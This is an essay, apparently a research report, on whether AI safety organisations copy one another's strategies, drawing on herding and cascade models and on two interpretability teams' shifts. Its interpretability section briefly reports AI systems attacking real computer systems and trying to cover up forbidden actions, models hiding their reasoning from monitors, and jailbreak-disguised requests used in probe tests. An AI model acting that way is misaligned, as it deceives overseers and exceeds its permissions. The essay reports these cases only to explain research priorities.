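Changes of plan are much harder to find than changes of forecast. 80,000 Hours made AGI its main focus in 2025, citing short timelines, and still had that focus in July 2026. There are few public reversals by other organisations, and few recorded pivots of any kind. The effect of timelines is also hard to isolate in early 2025. Donald Trump had just returned to the US presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap reasoning model, and OpenAI and its partners had announced data centres worth $500 billion. Any of these could have led an AI safety organisation to change its plans.

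A simple calculation suggests why few organisations would have changed back. The imaginary training organisation described earlier switches when its directors have 50% confidence in very advanced AI within five years. If they had adopted Kokotajlo's forecasts, they would have switched before 2025 and stayed switched, since even his latest median, in January 2026, was just under five years away. If they had trusted Lifland, whose median was always about six years away or more, they would never have switched. Metaculus would not have led them to switch either. For this organisation, the choice of forecaster mattered more than all the changes in forecasts during 2025.

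An organisation that looked only four years ahead would have fared worse. If it had followed Kokotajlo's timelines, it would have returned to its old programme in August 2025 and abandoned it again in April 2026, after eight months, which is barely long enough to recruit a class of students. Organisations that respond slowly, or that require strong evidence before reversing a decision, would have made neither move.

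The AI Futures Project did more policy work in 2026. In July it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of, and in August it published proposals for US regulation. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Shorter timelines may have encouraged this work, but it looks more like an expansion than a change of strategy, because the group was already spending most of its time on its next big scenario in April and continued to publish forecasts.

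Views on slowing AI down changed more visibly. Wiblin had declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. By July 2026 he thought the field was approaching the point where the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, which put him close to his own switching threshold. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort to build the tools to manage the speed of AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all said they wanted the world to be able to coordinate a pause. This resembles correlated switching more closely than anything that followed the first reasoning models, although signing a statement is a much smaller step for an organisation than changing its work.

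### Two interpretability teams change direction

Interpretability researchers changed what they worked on, and one team published the experiments that helped persuade it to change. For several years, much of the field had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking them down into parts that people can understand and explaining how those parts produce the network's behaviour. The main obstacle is that a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single activation often responds to many unrelated things.

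A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites this list in terms of a large dictionary of directions. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. In the standard version, training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, so that nearly all of them are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hoped that each direction would then stand for one recognisable concept, such as "legal language". Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in the method. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, refined the training, and an early progress update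 from Google DeepMind named scaling the method to larger models as one of the team's two main goals.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported that they were giving this research lower priority. They had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's language models. They compared these with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They trained both on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, then tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with tricks that were not in the training data.

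The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new requests. A classifier that used a single direction from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 directions fitted them, but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's approximation instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information. The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had used sparse autoencoders to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data that the probe might otherwise have learned.

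Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited negative findings on other classification tasks, on making models forget information and on steering models' behaviour, and thought that if the method were a great advance, it should have been easier to find uses for it. They did not abandon the method, because they still expected it to help with unexplained failures in models, and they would return to it if its central problems became easier to solve.

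Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the larger change on 1 December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year, the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". It would now try to solve problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, choose those where its skills gave it an advantage, and measure its progress by experiment.

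Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it.

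Lindsey also gave reasons for urgency. Safety staff often check a model by reading its written reasoning, which becomes less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

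### Did the teams reach their conclusions separately?

The two teams gave largely different reasons. DeepMind's reasons began with the failure of a favoured tool against a simple alternative. Anthropic's were mainly about a growing need for results, and several concern models that did not exist when DeepMind's team changed course, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's team simply copied DeepMind's. However, Lindsey dates the start of the Anthropic team's shift to roughly a year before the announcement, and some of the evidence is more recent than the start of the shift. The performance of Mythos 5.2 can explain why the team continued in its new direction, but not why it changed direction in the first place.

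The teams had also been in close contact for years. DeepMind's early progress update said that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included Lindsey from Anthropic and Neel Nanda from DeepMind, came out in January, before either team announced its change. Smith and colleagues later referred readers to it for more of the flaws in sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether Claude could tell that it was being tested had influenced his thinking. Anthropic's researchers may have helped to inspire the pragmatic approach before their own team formally adopted it.

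Some of the outside evidence DeepMind cited came from people close to its team. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks, including spotting poor data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were among the co-authors. The two lead authors did the work under Nanda's supervision in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. One of them, Joshua Engels, later co-wrote DeepMind's case for pragmatic interpretability. The experiments are sound evidence about sparse autoencoders, but treating the paper as an outside group's judgement would count some of the same people twice.

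A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), has since tested sparse autoencoders more independently in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Nobody knows the true concepts inside a real language model, so the group built an artificial setting where the correct answers were known. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. DeepMind's doubts about the tool therefore have good support from outside the team. There is much less outside support for the wider judgement that researchers should favour work likely to give useful results early, because that judgement depends on timelines and on how soon the ambitious programme could succeed.

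The episode is suggestive but limited evidence of correlated switching. Two teams moved in the same direction for partly shared reasons, but they announced their changes a year apart. Both teams are inside AI companies whose main strategies did not change, so neither change was a full pivot. The case does show that teams in regular contact can arrive at similar priorities without running the same experiments.

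### Who still pursues the older aim?

Some of Anthropic's own researchers still pursue the older goal of reading a neural network like a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) started from that hope in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a single-layer language model and studied which of its internal connections are useful and which are side effects of packing many functions into a small space. They published this in August 2026, when Anthropic's shift was well under way, so the change of priorities left some room for the old programme.

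Goodfire, an interpretability company, is pursuing the same goal by a different method. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons are simple enough to describe and predict after all. If they are right, much of the field turned to learned dictionaries to solve a problem that was smaller than it seemed. The failure of sparse autoencoders would then be weak evidence about whether full reverse-engineering is possible, and it would have been a mistake for the field to abandon that goal along with the tool.

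Goodfire may not stay independent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors. A deal could provide far more money and computing power for work on the older aim, but it would also subject one of the main groups still pursuing that aim to the priorities of a large AI company.

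## Can organisations that copy each other end up wrong together?

An organisation that is unsure about a strategy can learn from what others have chosen. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that people who sensibly learn this way can all make the same mistake, even if most of them hold evidence against it. In its example, 100 diners arrive one at a time at two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour B.

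The one diner with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The next diner has a tip for B, but can work out that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, leaving only the initial 51% chance that A is better, so this diner also chooses A. The second diner would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision, as does everyone after. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

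Each diner after the first made a reasonable choice, but the second diner's choice hid a tip that would have helped everyone after them. If the second diner had followed that tip, the third would have known of one tip for each restaurant, added their own tip for B, and gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reached the same idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, each actor does best to follow those who went before and ignore its own information. These actors copy only because they want to be right, unlike actors who copy to protect their standing.

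### A worked example

Suppose 21 organisations decide in turn whether to move from technical research to governance. The same answer is right for all of them, and at the start both answers are equally likely to be right. Each organisation has a private signal, such as an impression from talking to officials, that is right 70% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. Each organisation sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

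The first organisation has only its own signal, so it follows that signal. The second also follows its own, either because the two signals agree or because they cancel out and it defaults to its own. Everyone can therefore infer both signals from the two choices.

If both organisations moved to governance and the third has a signal against moving, then two signals favour moving and one opposes it. The odds that moving is right are 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. The third organisation therefore moves, as it would have done with a favourable signal, so its choice reveals nothing about its signal. The fourth organisation and all later ones learn no more from earlier choices than the third did, so they also move whatever their own signals, in a cascade started by the first two matching choices.

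If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third organisation is back where the first began. For each new pair, there is a 49% chance that both signals are right, a 9% chance that both are wrong and a 42% chance that they differ. The probability that the cascade is wrong when it comes is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

There is a 93% chance that a cascade will have started by the time six organisations have chosen. If one has, the choices of the other 15 add nothing to what the field knows.

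Copying helps each organisation, since one that relied only on its own signal would be wrong 30% of the time. But a majority vote of all 21 signals would be wrong only about 2.6% of the time, so the cascade leaves most of the organisations' combined information unused. Copying also makes it far more likely that they are all wrong together. If they decided separately, about six would usually be wrong, and all 21 would be wrong about once in 96 billion cases. With copying, all 21 are wrong whenever the first two signals are, which happens 9% of the time.

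Small changes to the example make a large difference to the result. The table gives the probability that organisations late in the line choose wrongly.

| How the organisations decide | Probability of a late mistake |
|---|---|
| Each follows only its own signal | 30% |
| A known leader with a 71% signal goes first | 29% |
| They copy, and toss a coin when the evidence is balanced | 24.7% |
| They copy, and follow their own signal when it is balanced | 15.5% |
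| As above, but the first five choose without seeing one another | 9.9% |
| As above, but the first eleven choose without seeing one another | 5.1% |
| They can all see every signal | 2.6% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues used the coin-toss rule in 1992. It makes matters worse because the second organisation sometimes copies the first by chance, and later ones can't tell that copy from a real second signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, points out that a little overconfidence therefore helps the group. An organisation that slightly overrates its own judgement will break ties in favour of its own signal, which reveals that signal to the others.

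In the example, a respected leader does the most harm by going first. If everyone knows that the first organisation's signal is right 71% of the time and their own only 70%, they should all copy it immediately, and the field ends up with only one organisation's information. If the leader went second, its small advantage would do much less damage. Some courts have guarded against this problem. The review cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, whose judges voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges would not simply follow senior ones.

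In some rows, the first five or eleven organisations choose without seeing one another's choices. This applies a suggestion by Banerjee, who showed that people who did not yet know their place in the line might all agree to restrict the first few in this way. The early organisations would give up the chance to learn from others, but later ones would have more signals to draw on.

### Why cascades break easily

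A long cascade can rest on little evidence. In the worked example, it rests on a lead of two signals, whether three organisations have joined or three hundred. Suppose a public report as reliable as one private signal comes out against governance. The next organisation then counts two signals for moving and one against. If its own signal is also against, the evidence is balanced and it stays in technical research. Choices depend on private signals again, so the field can start to learn from them.

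Conformity is more stable than a cascade when people conform to avoid punishment, or because a product is more useful when many others own it, since each new follower makes it harder to leave. Bikhchandani and colleagues proposed cascades partly to explain why some fashions collapse so quickly. They also calculated the effect of a few public reports on a line of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. The probability of ending in the correct cascade is 81% with no reports, 86% with an average of one report along the whole line, and 98% with ten.

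However, a report released before anyone has decided can do harm. If it is only slightly more reliable than each private signal, it is rational for everyone to follow it from the start, so their choices don't reveal their own evidence. A prominent AI forecast could have this effect on organisations that had been about to make their own.

Cascades are fragile only if people understand how little evidence a long line of followers provides. An organisation that mistook five matching choices for five independent signals would be 98.6% sure that the choices were right, when it should be 84.5% sure. The review describes models by Bohren and by Eyster and Rabin in which people make this mistake. Their confidence in a wrong answer can keep growing as more people follow, and modest contrary news no longer changes anyone's mind.

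### Strong evidence and published reasons

In the worked example, no organisation can have very strong evidence. Two matching choices give odds of 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, that they are right. A 70% signal can shift the odds by a factor of only 2.3, so it can't reverse them. An organisation with contrary evidence stronger than 5.4 to 1, perhaps from testing an unreleased AI model, would act on that evidence instead of copying. Others might then follow it, since an organisation that goes against earlier choices presumably has a good reason.

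The economists Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that a group can settle on the wrong answer for good if there is a limit to how strong private evidence can be. Without a limit, someone might still have evidence strong enough to reject the view of any majority, however large, and the group eventually settles on the right answer.

That result offers limited comfort to a small field, because the wait for such evidence can be extremely long. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review, no data could distinguish a world where very strong signals are extremely rare from one where they don't exist. The result also depends on evidence being free. Suppose each organisation in the example has to pay even a small amount for its signal. The second organisation can already copy the first one's choice, which is right 70% of the time. Its own signal could at best produce a tie, so it isn't worth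 buying. The same is true for every later organisation, so the whole field copies the first and is wrong 30% of the time. In practice, a small organisation might need several weeks of staff time to do its own review of AI timelines, when a respected group has already published one.

Publishing reasons as well as choices is a more dependable remedy. If organisations can see all the earlier signals, each new signal adds to the shared evidence, and enough contrary ones will reverse the majority. But the published reasons have to include the evidence that an organisation overruled. In the worked example, the third organisation would need to say that its own conversations with officials had gone badly and that it was moving because two others had. If it gave only the arguments for moving, its signal would stay as hidden as if it had given no reasons.

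Partial disclosure may not be enough to prevent wrong cascades. The review describes a version of the model in which each actor also sees the private signal of the one immediately before it. Wrong cascades still form and can last forever, because everyone eventually faces a majority large enough to outweigh two signals. Actual conversation may be closer to this case than to full disclosure, since people tend to pass on one or two reasons rather than everything they have heard.

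Finer choices can also reveal more. An organisation that moves 30% of its budget to governance tells others more about its confidence than one that can only move or stay. But adding a compromise option can backfire. Suppose the right share for governance is either nothing or everything, and an organisation's loss is the square of its distance from the right share. If it can choose only nothing, half or everything, an organisation whose signal is right 70% of the time should choose half whichever way the signal points, because the expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for following the signal. The first organisation's choice then reveals nothing about its signal, and everyone copies the compromise. With five evenly spaced options, the first choice does reveal the signal, and the typical error among the last organisations to choose falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. When signals are barely better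 than guesses, even 49 options do no better than three.

### Do people copy as much as the theory predicts?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Participants each saw a private draw from the same urn, then took turns publicly guessing which urn it was. They earned money for correct guesses. If the early guesses agreed, later participants had good reason to follow them whatever their own draws showed. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which it was rational to follow earlier guesses.

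Later evidence suggests that people copy too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this kind, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people. He worked out which choices paid best, given how the other participants behaved. When people would have done best to follow others against their own signal, they failed to do so more often than not. An earlier version of the paper reported that they earned 53% of what was possible in these situations, barely more than by choosing at random. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

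Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that Weizsäcker had judged people too harshly. He had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, even though the experimenters had told participants the true figures. With the true figures, and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, people followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, instead of 44%. They also earned 87% of what was possible. They still favoured their own signals, but the odds needed for them to follow others fell to about 1.6 to 1. In a separate large experiment by the same researchers, the bias almost disappeared.

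If people in AI safety organisations behave like the participants in these studies, agreement in the field reflects more independent judgement than the simplest theory of herding predicts, and some organisations would do better if they listened to others more. *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, drew this last lesson from Weizsäcker's results and suggested that people may rely on their own evidence partly because copying makes them look unsure of their own analysis.

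A mild preference for one's own evidence does not always prevent a cascade, though. In the worked example, the third organisation faces odds of 7 to 3, or 2.3 to 1, that its signal is wrong. That is above both estimates of the odds at which people abandon their own signal, so the average participant would copy. If signals were right 65% of the time, the odds would be about 1.9 to 1. On Weizsäcker's estimate, the third organisation would then follow its own signal, a cascade would need a lead of three signals, and the probability of a wrong cascade would be 13.5%. On the later estimate, the organisation would still copy, and the probability would be 22.5%.

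*Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) also tested whether people mistake copies for independent support. Participants took turns estimating the value of a good after seeing earlier participants' estimates and a private signal. The results fitted a model in which people overrate their own signals and contradicted one in which they count repeated information twice.

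Participants in the laboratory knew how reliable the signals were, and they had little reason to think that the person before them was wiser than they were. Directors of AI safety organisations have to guess how good other organisations' evidence is, and they may give a famous group far more credit than a participant would give an anonymous stranger's draw from an urn. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people don't copy blindly, but weaker evidence about how they treat a leader.

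### Do strategy announcements fit the model?

In the best-known changes of strategy, the organisations published their reasons, so the assumption that they hide them is clearly wrong for these cases. MIRI explained its reasons at length in its announcement and included a dissent. Readers who saw only the choice might have inferred that MIRI was very confident in policy, but the explanation corrected that impression. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the experiments that had disappointed it, which is about as close as an organisation can come to showing a private signal.

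Other evidence is harder to publish, such as something learned from a confidential talk with an official, a funder's private advice or an unreleased AI model. Some organisations also change gradually through hiring and never announce it, so their peers see new job titles and must guess the reasons. The model fits these quiet changes better than it fits changes that are publicly explained at length.

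Organisations don't take turns in a fixed order either. Several may decide in the same few months without knowing one another's plans. If their choices match, the agreement is stronger evidence than the same number of matching choices in a cascade, because none of them could have copied the others. Organisations can also choose to wait. In a model by Zhang (1997), which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their review, those with the best information have the least to gain from waiting. Everyone holds back until the best-informed actor moves, and then the others all follow at once. A sudden wave of changes could therefore rest on a single organisation's information, although a common response to public news would look the same.

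It is more doubtful that organisations have much private information. Much of the evidence about AI capabilities is public, and two directors who read the same test results have no separate signals about them to hide. Each can still interpret the results independently, and those interpretations are the field's only protection against a mistake in the usual way of reading them. Copying removes that protection. But if nobody was forming their own interpretation, copying loses little, because the organisations would have chosen the same strategy without looking at one another.

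The 2.6% error rate for pooled signals also assumes that errors are independent and that there is no model error. Suppose that in one case out of ten, an assumption shared by all 21 organisations makes every signal point the wrong way. The pooled judgement would then be wrong at least 10% of the time, however openly the organisations shared their reasons.

Another assumption is that one answer is right for everybody. But a group of mathematicians and a group of lawyers can share a view of the future and still have good reason to do different work. The value of a strategy may also fall as more organisations adopt it. Banerjee expected herding to weaken when rewards shrink as more people follow or when being first earns a bonus, and to strengthen when people gain by doing what others do. An organisation could conclude that MIRI was right to turn to policy and for that reason look for work MIRI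 had left undone.

The record after 2023 includes few other technical groups that followed MIRI and the Center for AI Safety in changing strategy. A simple cascade, in which organisations copy each other's choices without weighing the reasons, should have produced many more changes. Other groups may have held back because their skills were different, or because they could judge the published reasons for themselves. Copying may have been more common among individuals choosing jobs.

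The swings in timeline forecasts during 2025 and 2026 are consistent with the fragility that the theory predicts, but forecasters were also responding to public news and correcting their models. Strategies are harder to reverse than forecasts. In the model, each actor decides once, and a broken cascade changes only what later actors do. An organisation that has dismissed its researchers and hired lobbyists can't easily switch back if the case for moving turns out to be weak, though newcomers can choose differently.

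### Should organisations defer to one another?

People in the field disagree about how much to defer to others' judgement. The case for deference is that others often know more, and both the worked example and the experiments show that ignoring them leads to worse results. In the example, copying halves an organisation's risk of error. The case against is that when an organisation defers, its choice is useless as evidence to anyone else.

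Much of this disagreement disappears once people separate the beliefs they act on from the beliefs they report. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum often distinguish between an independent impression, based only on a person's own evidence and reasoning, and an all-things-considered belief, which also accounts for what others think. A person can act on their all-things-considered belief and still tell people their independent impression.

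In the worked example, the third organisation's independent impression is that moving to governance has a 30% chance of being right. After it takes the two earlier choices into account, its all-things-considered belief is 70%. It moves, but it publishes both numbers. If the fourth organisation also has a signal against moving, it counts two signals on each side and follows its own. Had it seen only the earlier choices, it would have moved. If all 21 organisations published both numbers, the last would know every signal and would be wrong only 2.6% of the time. No organisation would have to act against its best judgement to help the others.

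Kokotajlo disclosed that he had partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on one input to his August 2026 forecast. Without that disclosure, readers might have counted the three forecasters' views on the input as separate evidence.

Independent impressions are hard to give because people may have forgotten, or never noticed, which of their beliefs came from others, as Jorgensen suspected. Someone who states an impression after a discussion has probably absorbed part of what the others said, so it helps to write impressions down beforehand, or to let junior staff speak first, as the Sanhedrin did with its junior members.

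Pooling opinions better also does not keep several strategies in use. If 21 organisations shared all their signals, the later ones would nearly always make the same choice, and they would usually be right. When they were wrong, almost nobody would be working on the alternative. Models of scientific communities suggest a separate reason to limit communication, which is that it keeps researchers testing rival approaches for longer.

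## Do reputation and concentrated funding push organisations toward the same strategy?

The organisations in a cascade copy one another because they want to be right. A director may also copy others to protect their own reputation, since being wrong alone can damage it more than being wrong with others. Economists call this reputational herding. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that it can lead managers to imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information, which is rational for their careers but wasteful for society.

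### Why agreement looks like ability

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each is either able or unable, and neither knows which he or she is. An able manager's private signal is informative about whether the investment will be profitable, while an unable manager's signal is noise. Able managers' signals are also correlated, because they reflect parts of the same truth. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out a simple version in which two able managers always receive the same signal.

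The same version can describe two research directors, Ada and Ben, who must choose between technical research and governance. Both options are equally likely to be right. Funders think each director has a 50% chance of being able. Each director receives a signal about which option is right, which is correct 80% of the time for an able director and 50% of the time for an unable one. Ada chooses first and follows her signal. Ben sees her choice before making his own. The funders eventually learn which option was right and revise their opinion of both directors.

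In this version, two able directors never disagree, so when two directors do disagree, the funders can infer that at least one is unable. The table gives the probability the funders would assign to Ben being able if he followed his own signal. The last column is for a harder problem, on which able directors are right only 60% of the time.

| Ben's result | Able directors right 80% of the time | Able directors right 60% of the time |
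|---|---|---|
| Right, with Ada | 65% | 62% |
| Right alone | 53% | 40% |
| Wrong, with Ada | 46% | 57% |
| Wrong alone | 13% | 27% |

Suppose Ada chooses governance and Ben's signal favours technical research. The two signals cancel out, so Ben thinks each option is equally likely to be right. On the easier problem, following his own signal would give him an expected reputation of 33%, the average of 53% and 13%. Copying Ada would give him about 56%, the average of 65% and 46%. He therefore copies her, so nobody else learns what his signal was.

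Funders who understand Ben's incentives will stop treating his agreement as a good sign, so his reputation will stay at 50% if he agrees. But he still has no reason to dissent. If the funders take a contrary choice as proof of a contrary signal, dissent would again lower his reputation to 33%.

On the harder problem, Ben would rather be wrong with Ada (57%) than right alone (40%), because the funders would expect two able people to make the same mistake when the evidence misled them. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1936 that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In this model, Keynes's remark holds only if able people are often wrong, which is a fair description of forecasts about advanced AI.

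Copying is most wasteful when switching is expensive. If the expense means that a mistaken switch loses 1.5 times what a correct one gains, an organisation should switch only when it is at least 60% confident that the switch is correct. Ben is only 50% confident in governance after the conflicting signals, so he should stay in technical research, but he moves anyway to protect his reputation.

### How much depends on correlated signals?

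If able directors' signals were independent, disagreement would not count against Ben. The funders would judge him only on whether he was right, and would put his chance of being able at 62% if he was right and 29% if he was wrong. With the evidence balanced, he would expect their estimate to average about 45% whichever option he chose, so he could follow his own signal without lowering his expected reputation. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that reputational herding requires able people's errors to be correlated.

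Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that this conclusion holds only when both options are equally likely to be right at the start, which is why Ben is indifferent. If everyone instead starts with 55% confidence in governance, Ben is still 55% confident after the two signals cancel out, and copying Ada gives him a better expected reputation (47%) than dissenting (43%). In a long enough line of directors, herding of this kind is certain to begin eventually. Correlation makes herding stronger because it adds a penalty for disagreement itself.

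Able directors in AI safety probably have correlated signals, since they study the same models and read the same research. They also wait a long time to learn whether they were right. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that some of the dangers the field worries about may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on its strategies. Until the outcome is known, funders can compare directors only with one another. On the easier problem, before anyone knew who was right, funders would put Ben's chance of being able at 60% if he agreed with Ada and 33% if he didn't.

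The model exaggerates the pressure in two ways. It assumes that directors care only about their reputation, whereas many people join this field because they are worried about the risks. It also assumes that funders see directors' choices but not their reasoning. A funder who reads the reasoning can recognise good work that reaches an unusual conclusion.

The pressure also varies with a director's standing. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models decision makers in firms and finds that those with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a bad outcome. MIRI fits this pattern, since it was one of the best-known groups in the field and changed strategy despite fearing it would lose donors. Among financial analysts who forecast companies' earnings, inexperienced analysts are more likely than experienced ones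 to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even when their forecasts are equally accurate, and they stay closer to the consensus. A young organisation that depends on its next grant is in a similar position.

### Credit for being first

Reputation can also push people toward different strategies if they earn it by making a discovery before anyone else. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, begins with an imaginary case of correlated switching. On the morning of 23 April 1787, the evidence gives the phlogiston theory of burning a 51% chance of being true and Lavoisier's new chemistry 49%. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they will all switch as soon as they hear the result. Kitcher considers this community badly run, because some chemists should keep working on each theory when the evidence is so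 evenly balanced.

He argues that ambition can produce this division of labour. Suppose 20 research groups can choose between two methods, A and B, and at most one of the methods can work. If n groups use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra groups. Let p be 60% for A and 30% for B, and let k be 0.5 for both. If every group simply picks the more promising method, all 20 will choose A, and the community will have a 60% chance of success.

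Now suppose the discovery carries a prize, and every group using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A group that shares A with 19 others has a 3% chance of the prize, but it would have a 12% chance if it were alone on B. Groups will leave A until none can gain by moving, which happens with 14 on A and six on B. The number of groups on each method is then roughly in proportion to its prospects. The community's chance of success rises to 88%, close to the 89% it would have with the best split of 11 and nine.

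Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if others were close behind. He treats this rule as a way to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

The mechanism can fail when a method needs several groups before it makes much progress. Kitcher also considers a case in which a method's chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as more groups join. If six groups are enough for each method to reach its full potential, a group that moved to B alone would have only a 2.2% chance of the prize, compared with 3% on A, so all 20 groups would stay on A. Two groups that moved together would have a 3.9% chance each, and others would then have reason to follow, so a small coordinated move can increase strategic diversity.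 Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once might solve the problem.

Giving credit for being first also depends on being able to tell who succeeded. A chemist can demonstrate the structure of a molecule, but nobody may ever know which organisation's work prevented an AI disaster, or whether one would have happened otherwise. Funders and peers may then give credit for looking sensible, which brings back the pressure to agree.

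Even in ordinary science, the priority rule rewards new findings more than checks on old ones. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the rule depends on findings being replicable, but that the rule discourages replication. This is a serious weakness for a field that may suffer from model error, because somebody has to retest its shared assumptions.

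### Which pressure is stronger in science?

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) measured how often biomedical scientists study new chemicals or new combinations of known ones. It used 6.5 million abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are linked once they have appeared in the same article. In articles published between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated earlier ones, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

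These shares hardly changed over the period, even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Many of the untested links were surely not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues thought scientists were still missing good opportunities.

New work did earn more citations if it was published. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. A scientist seeking the most citations would therefore choose a new link only if the project was at least 76% as likely to succeed as a conventional one (8.38/11.00), and a new chemical only if it was at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often, but they could not check this directly because failed projects produce no article.

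Winners of 137 scientific prizes had taken more of these risks than typical scientists, so the hope of exceptional recognition may explain why scientists innovate as much as they do, as Kitcher would expect. But in this field, credit did not draw most work away from established topics. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study in which some of the same researchers found that work within a field becomes more conservative as the field ages, while the most efficient strategies become riskier.

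These results show that scientists are cautious, but not that they fear disagreeing with their peers. A young chemist may repeat known links because a career requires regular publications. Many repeated links are also useful, since a chemical with known effects is often worth studying again.

The clearest sign that people in AI safety are looking for uncrowded problems is the wave of very small organisations founded since 2024. Many have one to five staff and specialise in a single topic, such as monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. But specialists can work on separate topics and still depend on the same assumption, for example that AI companies will adopt their tools.

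### Who pays for the work?

If most of a field's money comes from one funder, directors have a strong reason to learn what that funder believes and propose work that fits. They may do this without considering what their peers are doing, but the resulting similarity in strategy can look just like herding.

For years, Open Philanthropy was this kind of funder. The 2026 dataset of events in the field lists $764 million in individual grants and government programmes.

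| Source | Recorded funding |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $177 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it | $159 million |
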